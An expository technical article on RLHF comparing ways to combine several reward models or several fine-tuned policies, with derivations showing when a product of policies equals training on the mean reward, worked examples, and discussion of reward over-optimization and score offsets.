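# Combining fine-tuned policies versus combining reward estimates

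## Two places to combine: the reward or the trained model

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a program or a second model scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score only estimates what the developers want, and they often have more than one. They may have several imperfect estimates of the same quality, or separate scores for conflicting goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. They can merge the scores and train one model, or train one model per score and merge the models. Both methods use the same training procedure and share its main weakness.

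### Learning a reward and training against it

The best-known form of the procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the score comes from a model of people's preferences. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first fine-tune a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of responses to the same prompt and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model.

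A reward model is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, $r(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons in which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

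Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log P$ over the pairs. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. For mathematics or code, where a program can verify the answer, developers often use the program's result as the reward estimate instead of a learned score.

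The model under training is a policy: a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. Training starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, most often the instruction-tuned model, and looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

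The left-hand term is the average reward estimate. The other is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The penalty is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows quickly when the trained policy often gives responses that the reference policy almost never gives. A larger penalty strength $\beta$ keeps the trained policy closer to the reference policy. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include this penalty. The algebra that links the two routes starts from the objective's exact solution, which is the reference policy reweighted by an exponential of the reward.

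### Over-optimization and the gold reward

The weakness is over-optimization, in which training keeps raising the reward estimate while true quality stalls or falls. Researchers had often noticed the effect by 2022 but had not measured it carefully, because collecting enough human judgments cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by replacing the human judges with a model. They treated the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold reward, as the truth. A policy produced pairs of responses, the gold model marked the better one in each pair, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They generated 100,000 comparisons and kept 10% for testing. They then optimized a policy using only a small reward model, and could check the gold reward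 at any point in training.

As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Under reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve $d(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The researchers also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward, without changing the policy. With this method, the gold reward followed the curve $d(a - bd)$, which peaks at $d = a/2b$.

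Gao and colleagues attributed these curves to at least two kinds of error. Part of a reward model's error is noise, so optimization partly selects responses whose scores the noise has inflated. In the simplest model of this effect, the gold reward rises more slowly than the estimate but never falls. They thought the fall came mainly from responses unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model will keep favouring length past the point where it helps. In their runs, the KL penalty acted like stopping early on the same curve and did not fix the problem, though they warned that this finding might depend on the training settings.

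Later experiments used the same design with different details. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels in some runs, because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, small models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They studied how far a policy can safely move given the amount of preference data, a question the 2022 work had left open. They proved in a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, and then fitted this law to experiments. Under this law, doubling the useful $K$ requires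 roughly squaring the number of comparisons. Because adding data helps so slowly, developers have a reason to try combining several estimates.

Gao and colleagues named the main limits of this design. A gold model can fail to reflect what people want, and no experiment of this kind will reveal that failure. Reward models also tend to resemble one another, so a small model may agree with a gold model where it would not agree with a person.

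### Error and conflict

Developers combine models for two reasons, which papers do not always distinguish. One is to reduce error when all the models estimate the same target but each gets it wrong in its own way. Coste and colleagues, for example, built ensembles, usually of five reward models, trained on the same data with the same settings. The models differed only in the random seed, which set the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. When such models disagree about a response, at least one must be wrong. Agreement does less to show that they are right, because five models trained on the same data can all have learned to score longer responses higher.

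The other reason is conflict between members that represent different goals or different people. Each member may be perfectly accurate for its own target. For example, a response may score high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness, and both scores may be correct.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, gave both reasons for combining: reward estimates are imperfect, and human opinions differ. Their experiments include both cases. In one, two reward models scored summaries, one for completeness and the other for factual accuracy, so the goals conflicted. In another, four reward models with different architectures and training procedures all scored whether an assistant's answer was adequate, so their disagreement looks much more like error.

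The best rule for combining members may depend on whether they err or conflict. If they err, a penalty on disagreement is ordinary caution, and a member's weight reflects how much the developer trusts it. If they conflict, the same penalty pushes the policy away from anything that one group values and another dislikes, and the weight reflects how much a goal or a person counts, which no amount of data can settle.

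### The rules

Each of the $k$ members has a non-negative weight $w_i$, and the weights sum to one. Each rule for combining rewards turns a response's scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ into a single score, and training then proceeds as before.

- The mean reward is the weighted average of the scores, $r_{\mathrm{mean}}(x,y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)$.
- The worst-case reward is the lowest score that any member gives, $r_{\mathrm{worst}}(x,y) = \min_i r_i(x,y)$.
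- The lower confidence bound is the mean minus a penalty that grows with disagreement, here the variance of the scores times a chosen strength $\lambda$: $r_{\mathrm{LCB}}(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(r_i(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2$, where $\bar r$ is the equally weighted mean.

The arbitrary constant in a Bradley-Terry score doesn't affect how the mean ranks responses, because shifting one member's scores shifts every response's mean by the same amount. But it can change which member gives the lowest score, and it changes the variance, so the worst-case reward and the lower confidence bound make sense only once the scores share a zero. One way to do this is to shift each reward model's scores so that they average zero on the starting policy's responses, as Gao and colleagues did. Scores from different kinds of source can also differ in scale, which is one reason *Don't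 Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives for leaving the rewards separate.

On the policy side, the developer trains policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, with parameters $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$, and merges those.

- The mixture of policies is the weighted arithmetic mean of their probabilities, $\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x)$.
- The product of policies is the weighted geometric mean, rescaled to sum to one: $\pi_{\mathrm{prod}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}$, where $Z(x)$ does the rescaling.
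- The minimum of policies is the lowest probability that any policy gives each response, rescaled in the same way: $\pi_{\min}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\Delta(x)} \min_i \pi_i(y \mid x)$, where $\Delta(x) = \sum_y \min_i \pi_i(y \mid x)$ is the overlap.
- Weight averaging builds one network from the average of the parameters, $\theta = \sum_i w_i\, \theta_i$.
- Distillation trains a student $\pi_\theta$ to match the policies on its own responses, by minimizing $\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{T(x)}(y \mid x)\big]$, where $T(x)$ picks the teacher for prompt $x$.

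Rules that combine probabilities can favour different responses. Suppose one policy gives three possible responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the mixture is 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, so the two policies' top responses tie as the most likely. The equally weighted product, after normalization, is about 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31. The minimums sum to 0.5, which is the overlap, and normalize to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Both the product and the minimum favour the middle response, which neither policy ranked first.

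We can easily sample from a mixture by picking a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and using it to generate the whole response. The product is harder to sample from because $Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which is infeasible to compute. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines the models one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, taking a weighted sum of their logits, the raw scores behind their token probabilities. Liang and colleagues also sum logits, but they add a policy trained on failures and give it a negative weight.

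A rejection method can combine models by the minimum of their probabilities. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) draw a response from the equal mixture of the models. In the strictest setting of their algorithm, they accept it with probability equal to its lowest probability under any model divided by its average probability across the models. The system gives no answer after a fixed number of rejections. Their work extends a copyright protection method from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, in which Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) trained models on separate parts of a dataset and combined them to limit how far the output could depend on a work that only one of them had learned from.

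Mixed RL, which trains one model on pooled tasks, is a close reward-side counterpart to distillation. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) gives its objective as $\sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_i,\; y \sim \pi}[r_i(x,y)]$, where $D_i$ is the set of prompts for task $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its weight. This resembles the mean reward, except that each response gets a score only from the reward for its own task. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation commonly routes prompts the same way. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, trains seven specialists and sends each example to one of them. With this routing, there is no need to resolve disagreements between members over a single response.

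### What each route costs

Merging the rewards takes less compute if the developer wants a single fixed trade-off. It needs one reinforcement learning run however many reward models there are, and Coste and colleagues point out that fine-tuning extra copies of a reward model takes relatively little compute. The developer needs all the reward models during training but can discard them afterwards.

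Combining policies takes fewer training runs when the developer does not yet know the right trade-off, or when users want different ones. Two goals tried at weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 make eleven combinations, and three goals at the same spacing make 66. A developer who merges rewards needs a training run for each combination. Training one policy per goal takes only two or three runs, and the developer can then choose the weights by testing the combined model. Rame and colleagues proposed weight averaging largely for this reason.

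| What the developer merges | Training runs for N rewards | Models needed at use | Can the trade-off change after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, by any of the three rules | 1 per trade-off | 1 | Only with a new run |
| Policies, by mixture | N | N available, 1 working per response | Yes |
| Policies, by product | N | N, all working on every token | Yes |
| Policies, by minimum | N | N, all scoring each candidate | No, the rule has no weights |
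| Policies, by weight averaging | N | 1 | Yes, by averaging again |
| Policies, by distillation | N + 1 | 1 | Only with a new distillation run |

Engineering can reduce some of these figures. Shi and colleagues suggest storing each policy as a low-rank adapter, a small set of changes to one shared network. Liang and colleagues go further and train all their policies together as short learned prefixes to a single model. Memory and computation still grow with the number of policies, but the policies run in parallel, so each token takes about as long as one pass through the model. Among the alternatives to their method, Shi and colleagues also list training a single model that takes the desired trade-off from its prompt.

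The rules also differ in which models they can join. Weight averaging needs networks with the same architecture and the same starting point. The product, computed token by token, needs only a shared tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens), so it can join models of different sizes. The method of Kalai and colleagues needs a way to draw responses from each model and to obtain the probability the model gives to any response, but it doesn't need access to the model's internals.

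## When multiplying policies equals averaging rewards

If every policy fully solves its own training problem, their weighted product is exactly the policy that training once on the weighted mean reward would produce. The mixture and the minimum of policies also have counterparts among the reward rules, but these two matches hold only when the reward models share a zero point, and reward models trained on comparisons usually don't.

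### The optimal policy for one reward

For a single prompt $x$, the training objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

The policy that maximizes it multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and then rescales:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

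To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

The left-hand term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum. The penalty strength $\beta$ controls how sensitive the policy is to the scores. Scoring one point higher than another response multiplies a response's probability relative to the other's by about 2.7 at $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$.

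*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known use of this formula, which it takes from earlier work and solves for the reward. The reward is then $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which can be computed from a trained policy and its reference, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. This makes it possible to train a policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The derivations below don't need the value of $Z(x)$ either, only that it is the same for every response to a given prompt.

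### From the product to the mean reward

Suppose each policy $\pi_i$ is optimal for its own reward $r_i$, with its own normalizer $Z_i(x)$. Raising each to the power $w_i$ and multiplying gives

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\sum_i w_i}\; \exp\!\big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\big)}{\prod_i Z_i(x)^{w_i}}$$

The weights sum to one, so the reference policy appears to the first power, and the exponent contains the weighted mean reward. The denominator doesn't depend on $y$, so it cancels when we rescale the product to sum to one. The result is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{mean}}/\beta}$, so it is the optimal policy for the mean reward at the same $\beta$.

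Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, prove a more general version in which the weights can have any sum. The optimal policy for $\sum_i w_i r_i$ is then proportional to

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1 - \sum_i w_i} \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{w_i}$$

For the sum of two rewards, for example, the formula multiplies the two policies and divides by the reference policy. With a single reward and a weight of one half, it gives the geometric mean of the trained policy and the reference policy, which is the policy that training with twice the KL penalty would have produced. Liu and colleagues use this case to try out penalty strengths without retraining. The equivalence also means that the KL penalty works like the product rule, with the reference policy as an extra policy in the product.

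The equality holds under four conditions: each policy is the exact optimum for its reward, that optimum is taken over all possible distributions over responses, all policies share one reference policy, and all share one penalty strength $\beta$. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) lists most of these conditions. If each policy $i$ instead has its own penalty strength $\beta_i$, the product still optimizes a weighted sum of the rewards, but the weights become proportional to $w_i/\beta_i$, so a lightly penalized policy counts for more than its nominal weight. If the policies have different reference policies, the product optimizes the mean reward with a penalty for diverging from the weighted product of those references.

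The remaining condition is that the penalty must be the usual KL divergence, with the trained policy as the first argument. Shi and colleagues worked out the alternatives. If training instead penalizes the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the optimal policy for the mean reward is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( Z(x) + \sum_i w_i\, \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_i(y \mid x)} \right)^{-1}$$

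where $Z(x)$ is again whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Dropping that constant, as Shi and colleagues do for decoding, leaves the harmonic mean of the policies. A family of penalties called $\alpha$-divergences leads in the same way to other power means. For some penalties, including total variation and chi-squared distance, they have no such formula. Those penalties allow the optimal policy to give a response exactly zero probability, and a zero no longer reveals how bad the response's score was.

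Under the four conditions, the choice between averaging rewards and multiplying policies affects only computation and convenience. Any difference in quality must come from training that stops short of the optimum or from approximations in sampling, such as combining the policies one token at a time. The product is no more cautious than the mean. One policy can pull the product towards zero by giving a response a tiny probability, but it does this only when the response has a very low score or a tiny reference probability, and a very low score lowers the mean reward to the same extent. Coste and colleagues point out that averaging doesn't stop a policy from exploiting one reward model that scores a response too high, even when the others score it accurately. Since the two methods are equivalent under these conditions, the same is true of multiplying.

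### Optimism, pessimism and the other rules

More cautious rules need a different kind of average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, study the reward side of this question. They treat the reward as uncertain, with the ensemble's scores as samples of what it might be, and ask which single number should replace it in the training objective. They derive two answers:

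$$r_{\mathrm{opt}}(x,y) = \beta \log \sum_i w_i\, e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad r_{\mathrm{pess}}(x,y) = -\beta \log \sum_i w_i\, e^{-r_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

The optimistic reward, $r_{\mathrm{opt}}$, comes from Bayesian inference. If the rewards are shifted so that their maximum possible value is zero, $e^{r/\beta}$ can be interpreted as the probability that a response is good enough. Averaging this probability over the members and applying Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, gives a policy whose effective reward is $r_{\mathrm{opt}}$. This reward is never below the mean, so disagreement among the members raises a response's score, which is unhelpful when the concern is a policy exploiting scoring errors.

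The pessimistic reward is the lowest total an adversary can reach by shifting weight between the members, where the total is the expected score plus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original weights. The adversary does best by multiplying member $i$'s weight by $e^{-r_i/\beta}$ and rescaling. If two equally weighted members score a response 2 and 0, and $\beta = 1$, the adversary puts 88% of the weight on the lower score. The expected score falls to 0.24, the penalty adds 0.33, and the pessimistic reward is 0.57, compared with a mean of 1.

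Hahami and colleagues show that three rules from earlier experiments are special cases of the pessimistic reward. As the adversary's $\beta$ grows, moving weight becomes too expensive and the result approaches the mean reward. As it shrinks towards zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, which gives the worst-case reward. In between, expanding the formula gives

$$r_{\mathrm{pess}} = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots$$

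where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores and $\kappa_3$ measures their skew. Stopping after the variance gives the lower confidence bound with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the later terms vanish and the bound is exact.

A few months earlier, *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same pessimistic formula to choose among responses that a model had already generated, without any training. Its scores represent the satisfaction of different people, so the adversary changes the mix of users instead of the mix of reward models.

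Both papers work with rewards, but the same formulas describe merged policies. Write $u_i(y \mid x) = Z_i(x)\, \pi_i(y \mid x)$ for policy $i$ with its normalizer restored. By the closed-form solution, $u_i = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r_i/\beta}$. Averaging these quantities in different ways then gives

$$\sum_i w_i u_i = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{opt}}/\beta}, \qquad \Big(\sum_i \frac{w_i}{u_i}\Big)^{-1} = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{pess}}/\beta}, \qquad \min_i u_i = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r_{\mathrm{worst}}/\beta}$$

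Each right-hand side, after rescaling, is the optimal policy for the reward in its exponent. All of these are power means, $\big(\sum_i w_i u_i^p\big)^{1/p}$, and the matching reward for exponent $p$ is

$$r_p(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{p} \log \sum_i w_i\, e^{p\, r_i(x,y)/\beta}$$

| Rule for policies | Exponent $p$ | Matching reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture (arithmetic mean) | $1$ | Optimistic reward |
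| Product (geometric mean) | $\to 0$ | Mean reward |
| Harmonic mean | $-1$ | Pessimistic reward |
| Minimum | $\to -\infty$ | Worst-case reward |

The pessimistic formula uses the same $\beta$ for the penalty on the policy and the penalty on the adversary, and the exponent $p$ lets the two differ. Hahami and colleagues mention that they can differ by a factor $c$, which corresponds to $p = -1/c$. A developer can therefore keep the policy's KL penalty fixed and still choose any degree of caution between the product and the minimum.

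The tie matters in practice because developers often use a small $\beta$. With $k$ equally weighted members, the pessimistic reward is never more than $\beta \log k$ above the lowest score. For five members and $\beta = 0.01$, that is 0.016 points, so the pessimistic reward is almost the lowest score. By the same argument, the optimistic reward is almost the highest score. Coste and colleagues combined a KL penalty of 0.01 with a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$. The tied formula gives $\lambda = 50$, so their variance penalty was a hundred times weaker.

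A variance penalty that strong could also push the lower confidence bound below every score in the ensemble, whereas the exact formula's pessimistic reward always stays between the lowest score and the mean. With scores of 2 and 0 and $\lambda = 2$, for example, the bound is $-1$. Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten reward models, two of which flag a response that the other eight approve. They still recommend the variance version for small ensembles, because a single low outlier can dominate the exact formula and five members are too few to estimate skew. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% at that size.

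### Three responses

A small example shows how much the rules can differ. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference policy gives equal probability, and let $\beta = 1$. One reward model scores them $r_1 = (2, 0, 1)$ and another scores them $r_2 = (0, 2, 1)$. Each model's highest-scoring response is the other's lowest, and C is in the middle for both.

The exponentials of $r_1$ are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which rescale to $\pi_1 = (0.67, 0.09, 0.24)$. By symmetry $\pi_2 = (0.09, 0.67, 0.24)$. With equal weights:

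- The mixture of policies gives C a probability of 0.24, as each policy does. The optimistic reward agrees. It gives A and B 1.43 points each and C only 1.
- The mean reward is 1 for every response, so training on it leaves the uniform reference policy unchanged and C gets 0.33. The product gives the same answer, since $\sqrt{0.67 \times 0.09}$ is 0.24, the same as C's probability.
- The pessimistic reward is 0.57 for A and B and 1 for C. C gets 0.44, as it does under the harmonic mean of the policies.
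- The lower confidence bound with $\lambda = 0.5$ subtracts half the variance. The scores for A and B have a variance of 1, so these responses get 0.5, C keeps its full point, and its probability is 0.45.
- The worst-case reward is 0, 0 and 1, which gives C 0.58. The minimum of policies is (0.09, 0.09, 0.24) before rescaling, an overlap of 0.42, and it also gives C 0.58.

The variance in this example is calculated by dividing by the number of members, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, while Hahami and colleagues divide by one less. For two members, dividing by one less doubles the penalty and moves C from 0.45 to 0.58, so the same $\lambda$ can mean noticeably different rules in two papers when the ensemble is small.

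If the disagreement is error, the example favours the cautious rules, because C is the only response that neither reward model scores lowest. If it reflects two groups of users, the algebra doesn't determine whether the mixture or the minimum is better. The mixture gives each group its favourite about a third of the time, while the minimum usually gives both groups their second choice.

### Arbitrary offsets

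Now add 3 to every score in $r_2$, making it $(3, 5, 4)$. Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary constant, so the new version fits the comparison data exactly as well as the old one. Yet some of the rules now produce different policies:

| Rule | A, B, C before | A, B, C after adding 3 to $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of policies | 0.38, 0.38, 0.24 | unchanged |
| Optimistic reward | 0.38, 0.38, 0.24 | 0.12, 0.64, 0.24 |
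| Product of policies, or mean reward | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | unchanged |
| Harmonic mean of policies | 0.28, 0.28, 0.44 | unchanged |
| Pessimistic reward | 0.28, 0.28, 0.44 | 0.60, 0.11, 0.29 |
| Lower confidence bound, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.27, 0.27, 0.45 | 0.71, 0.04, 0.26 |
| Minimum of policies | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | unchanged |
| Worst-case reward | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 |

The constant added to $r_2$ multiplies every exponential and $Z_2(x)$ by $e^3$, so $\pi_2$ doesn't change, and neither does the result of any rule for merging policies. The mean reward rises by 1.5 for every response, which has no effect on training. But the lowest scores for the three responses are now 2, 0 and 1, which are the scores from $r_1$. The worst-case reward therefore no longer depends on $r_2$, and the compromise response is less than half as likely as before. Adding the constant to $r_1$ instead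 would have given B the highest worst-case reward.

The lower confidence bound goes further and gives A more probability than $r_1$ alone would. Suppose member $i$'s scores carry an offset $c_i$, and let $\bar c$ be the average offset. Expanding the variance shows that, apart from a constant, the penalized score is

$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_i \big[ 1 - 2\lambda (c_i - \bar c) \big]\, r_i(x,y) \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_i\big[r_i(x,y)\big]$$

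where $r_i$ now means the score without its offset. The offsets quietly change the members' weights, from 0.5 each in the example to 1.25 and $-0.25$. The second reward model counts against the responses it prefers. This happens to any member whose scores run more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the ensemble's average.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and have the same optimal policy. Comparison data therefore leave one constant per prompt undetermined, without affecting the optimal policy. The constant matters when a rule compares scores from different reward models in an ensemble. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the ensemble's minimum and median "meaningless" when its members have different constants.

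Zou and colleagues count it as an advantage that adding a constant to the reward leaves their measure of disagreement unchanged. This holds when every member's score shifts by the same amount, but it doesn't help when each member has its own offset.

Offsets are large in practice. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings and compared their scores on a 1 to 20 scale. For each prompt, they measured how much the better response's score varied across the models and how much its lead over the worse response varied. Offsets can't affect that lead.

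| Type of prompt | Mean variance of the score | Mean variance of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

For a rough estimate, assume that a model's errors on the two responses, apart from its offset, are independent and equally large. Offsets then account for about 72% of the variance in chat scores and 99% in reasoning scores. On the reasoning prompts, the models' offsets would typically differ from their average by about two points, while their errors on individual responses would be about a fifth of a point. The same model would then nearly always give the lowest score to both responses, so a worst-case reward over ten models would behave like a single model. A variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ would give a negative weight to any model more than one point above the average, perhaps a third of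 them. These figures show why raw scores need correcting first, though they don't apply to the experiments of Coste and colleagues, which used other models with other scales.

One correction, from Eisenstein and colleagues, adds a small term to the reward model's training loss, equal to the squared sum of the two scores in each comparison. This pulls each pair's average towards zero, but only on the training prompts, so members' offsets could still differ on new ones. Gao and colleagues shift each model's average score to zero, which removes a single constant per model and would miss offsets that vary from prompt to prompt. The most direct remedy is to sample several responses to each prompt and subtract each member's average over them. Hamidieh and colleagues do this before fitting the weights of their product. Zou and colleagues normalize each scorer within a prompt because both offset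 and scale differ between scorers.

Merging policies is another such correction. Dividing $u_i$ by $Z_i(x)$ is the same as subtracting $\beta \log Z_i(x)$ from every score, so the ordinary minimum of policies is optimal for the worst-case reward computed from the corrected scores $r_i - \beta \log Z_i$. In the same way, the mixture is optimal for the optimistic reward computed from these scores, and the harmonic mean for the pessimistic one. The size of the correction depends on $\beta$. When $\beta$ is large, $\beta \log Z_i(x)$ is close to the reference policy's average score, so the correction resembles subtracting a sample average. When $\beta$ is small, it approaches the best score that any response can get from that member, so the corrected score measures how far a response falls short of that best score. The minimum of the corrected scores is then highest for the response whose largest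 shortfall is smallest. In the example this is C, which is one point short for each member, while A and B are each two points short for one of them.

Policies preserve differences in reward scale. Doubling $r_2$ to $(0, 4, 2)$ makes $\pi_2$ sharper, and the product then gives B a probability of 0.51, as the mean reward does. The exact solution therefore does not support Liang and colleagues' argument that separate policies avoid problems of scale. That argument can hold for training recipes that discard the reward's scale, as Hamidieh and colleagues report that two of theirs do, but then the product no longer matches the mean of the original rewards.

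For some rewards the constant also carries information. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as ratings of toxicity or factual accuracy, have no free constant and need no adjustment. If the three extra points in the example came from such a model, the second member would be scoring all three responses well, and only the first would be giving any low scores. The right cautious choice would then be to follow $r_1$ alone, as the worst-case reward does. The minimum of policies would still give C a probability of 0.58, because the policies no longer contain the information that the second member scores A well.

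## How closely real models follow the equality

The product of policies gives the same policy as training on the mean reward when the probabilities refer to complete responses and every policy is the exact optimum for its reward. Neither condition holds for language models in practice. They generate text one token at a time, so developers usually combine their probabilities at each token, and real training runs stop short of the optimum. A small example can show the effect of combining by token, but to see the effect of incomplete training, researchers have to compare a combined policy with one trained directly on the combined reward.

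### Combining one token at a time

Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is a or b, the second is c or d, and the reference policy gives each of the four responses a probability of 1/4. Policy 1 gives "ac" a probability of 9/12 and each other response 1/12. Policy 2 does the same for "ad". With $\beta = 1$, each policy is optimal for a reward that scores that policy's most likely response $\log 9$, or about 2.2 points, above the other three.

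| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Product, whole responses | Product, token by token | Minimum, whole responses | Minimum, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| ad | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| bc | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| bd | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Starts with a | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

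Both policies start with "a" 10/12 of the time, so the token-level product and the token-level minimum do too. The policies conflict only at the second token, where Policy 1 gives c a probability of 0.9 and Policy 2 gives it 0.1. By then the combined model has produced "a", so it can only split evenly between c and d.

The error is larger for the minimum. Every complete response has probability 1/12 under at least one policy, so the whole-response minimum is uniform and does not favor "a". Responses sampled from the token-level minimum still start with "a" 83% of the time.

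For the product, Hamidieh and colleagues give the exact relation between the two versions. Let $Z_t(h_t)$ be the sum of the combined next-token probabilities after the prefix $h_t$, before rescaling. Then

$$\pi_{\mathrm{whole}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{token}}(y \mid x) \prod_t Z_t(h_t)$$

Each $Z_t$ measures how closely the policies agree about the next token. It is 1 when they agree completely and smaller otherwise. In the example it is $2\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.6$ after "a" and 1 after "b". Multiplying 0.83 by 0.6 and 0.17 by 1, then rescaling, gives the correct 0.75 for "a". Token-by-token combination loses this information because it rescales at every step.

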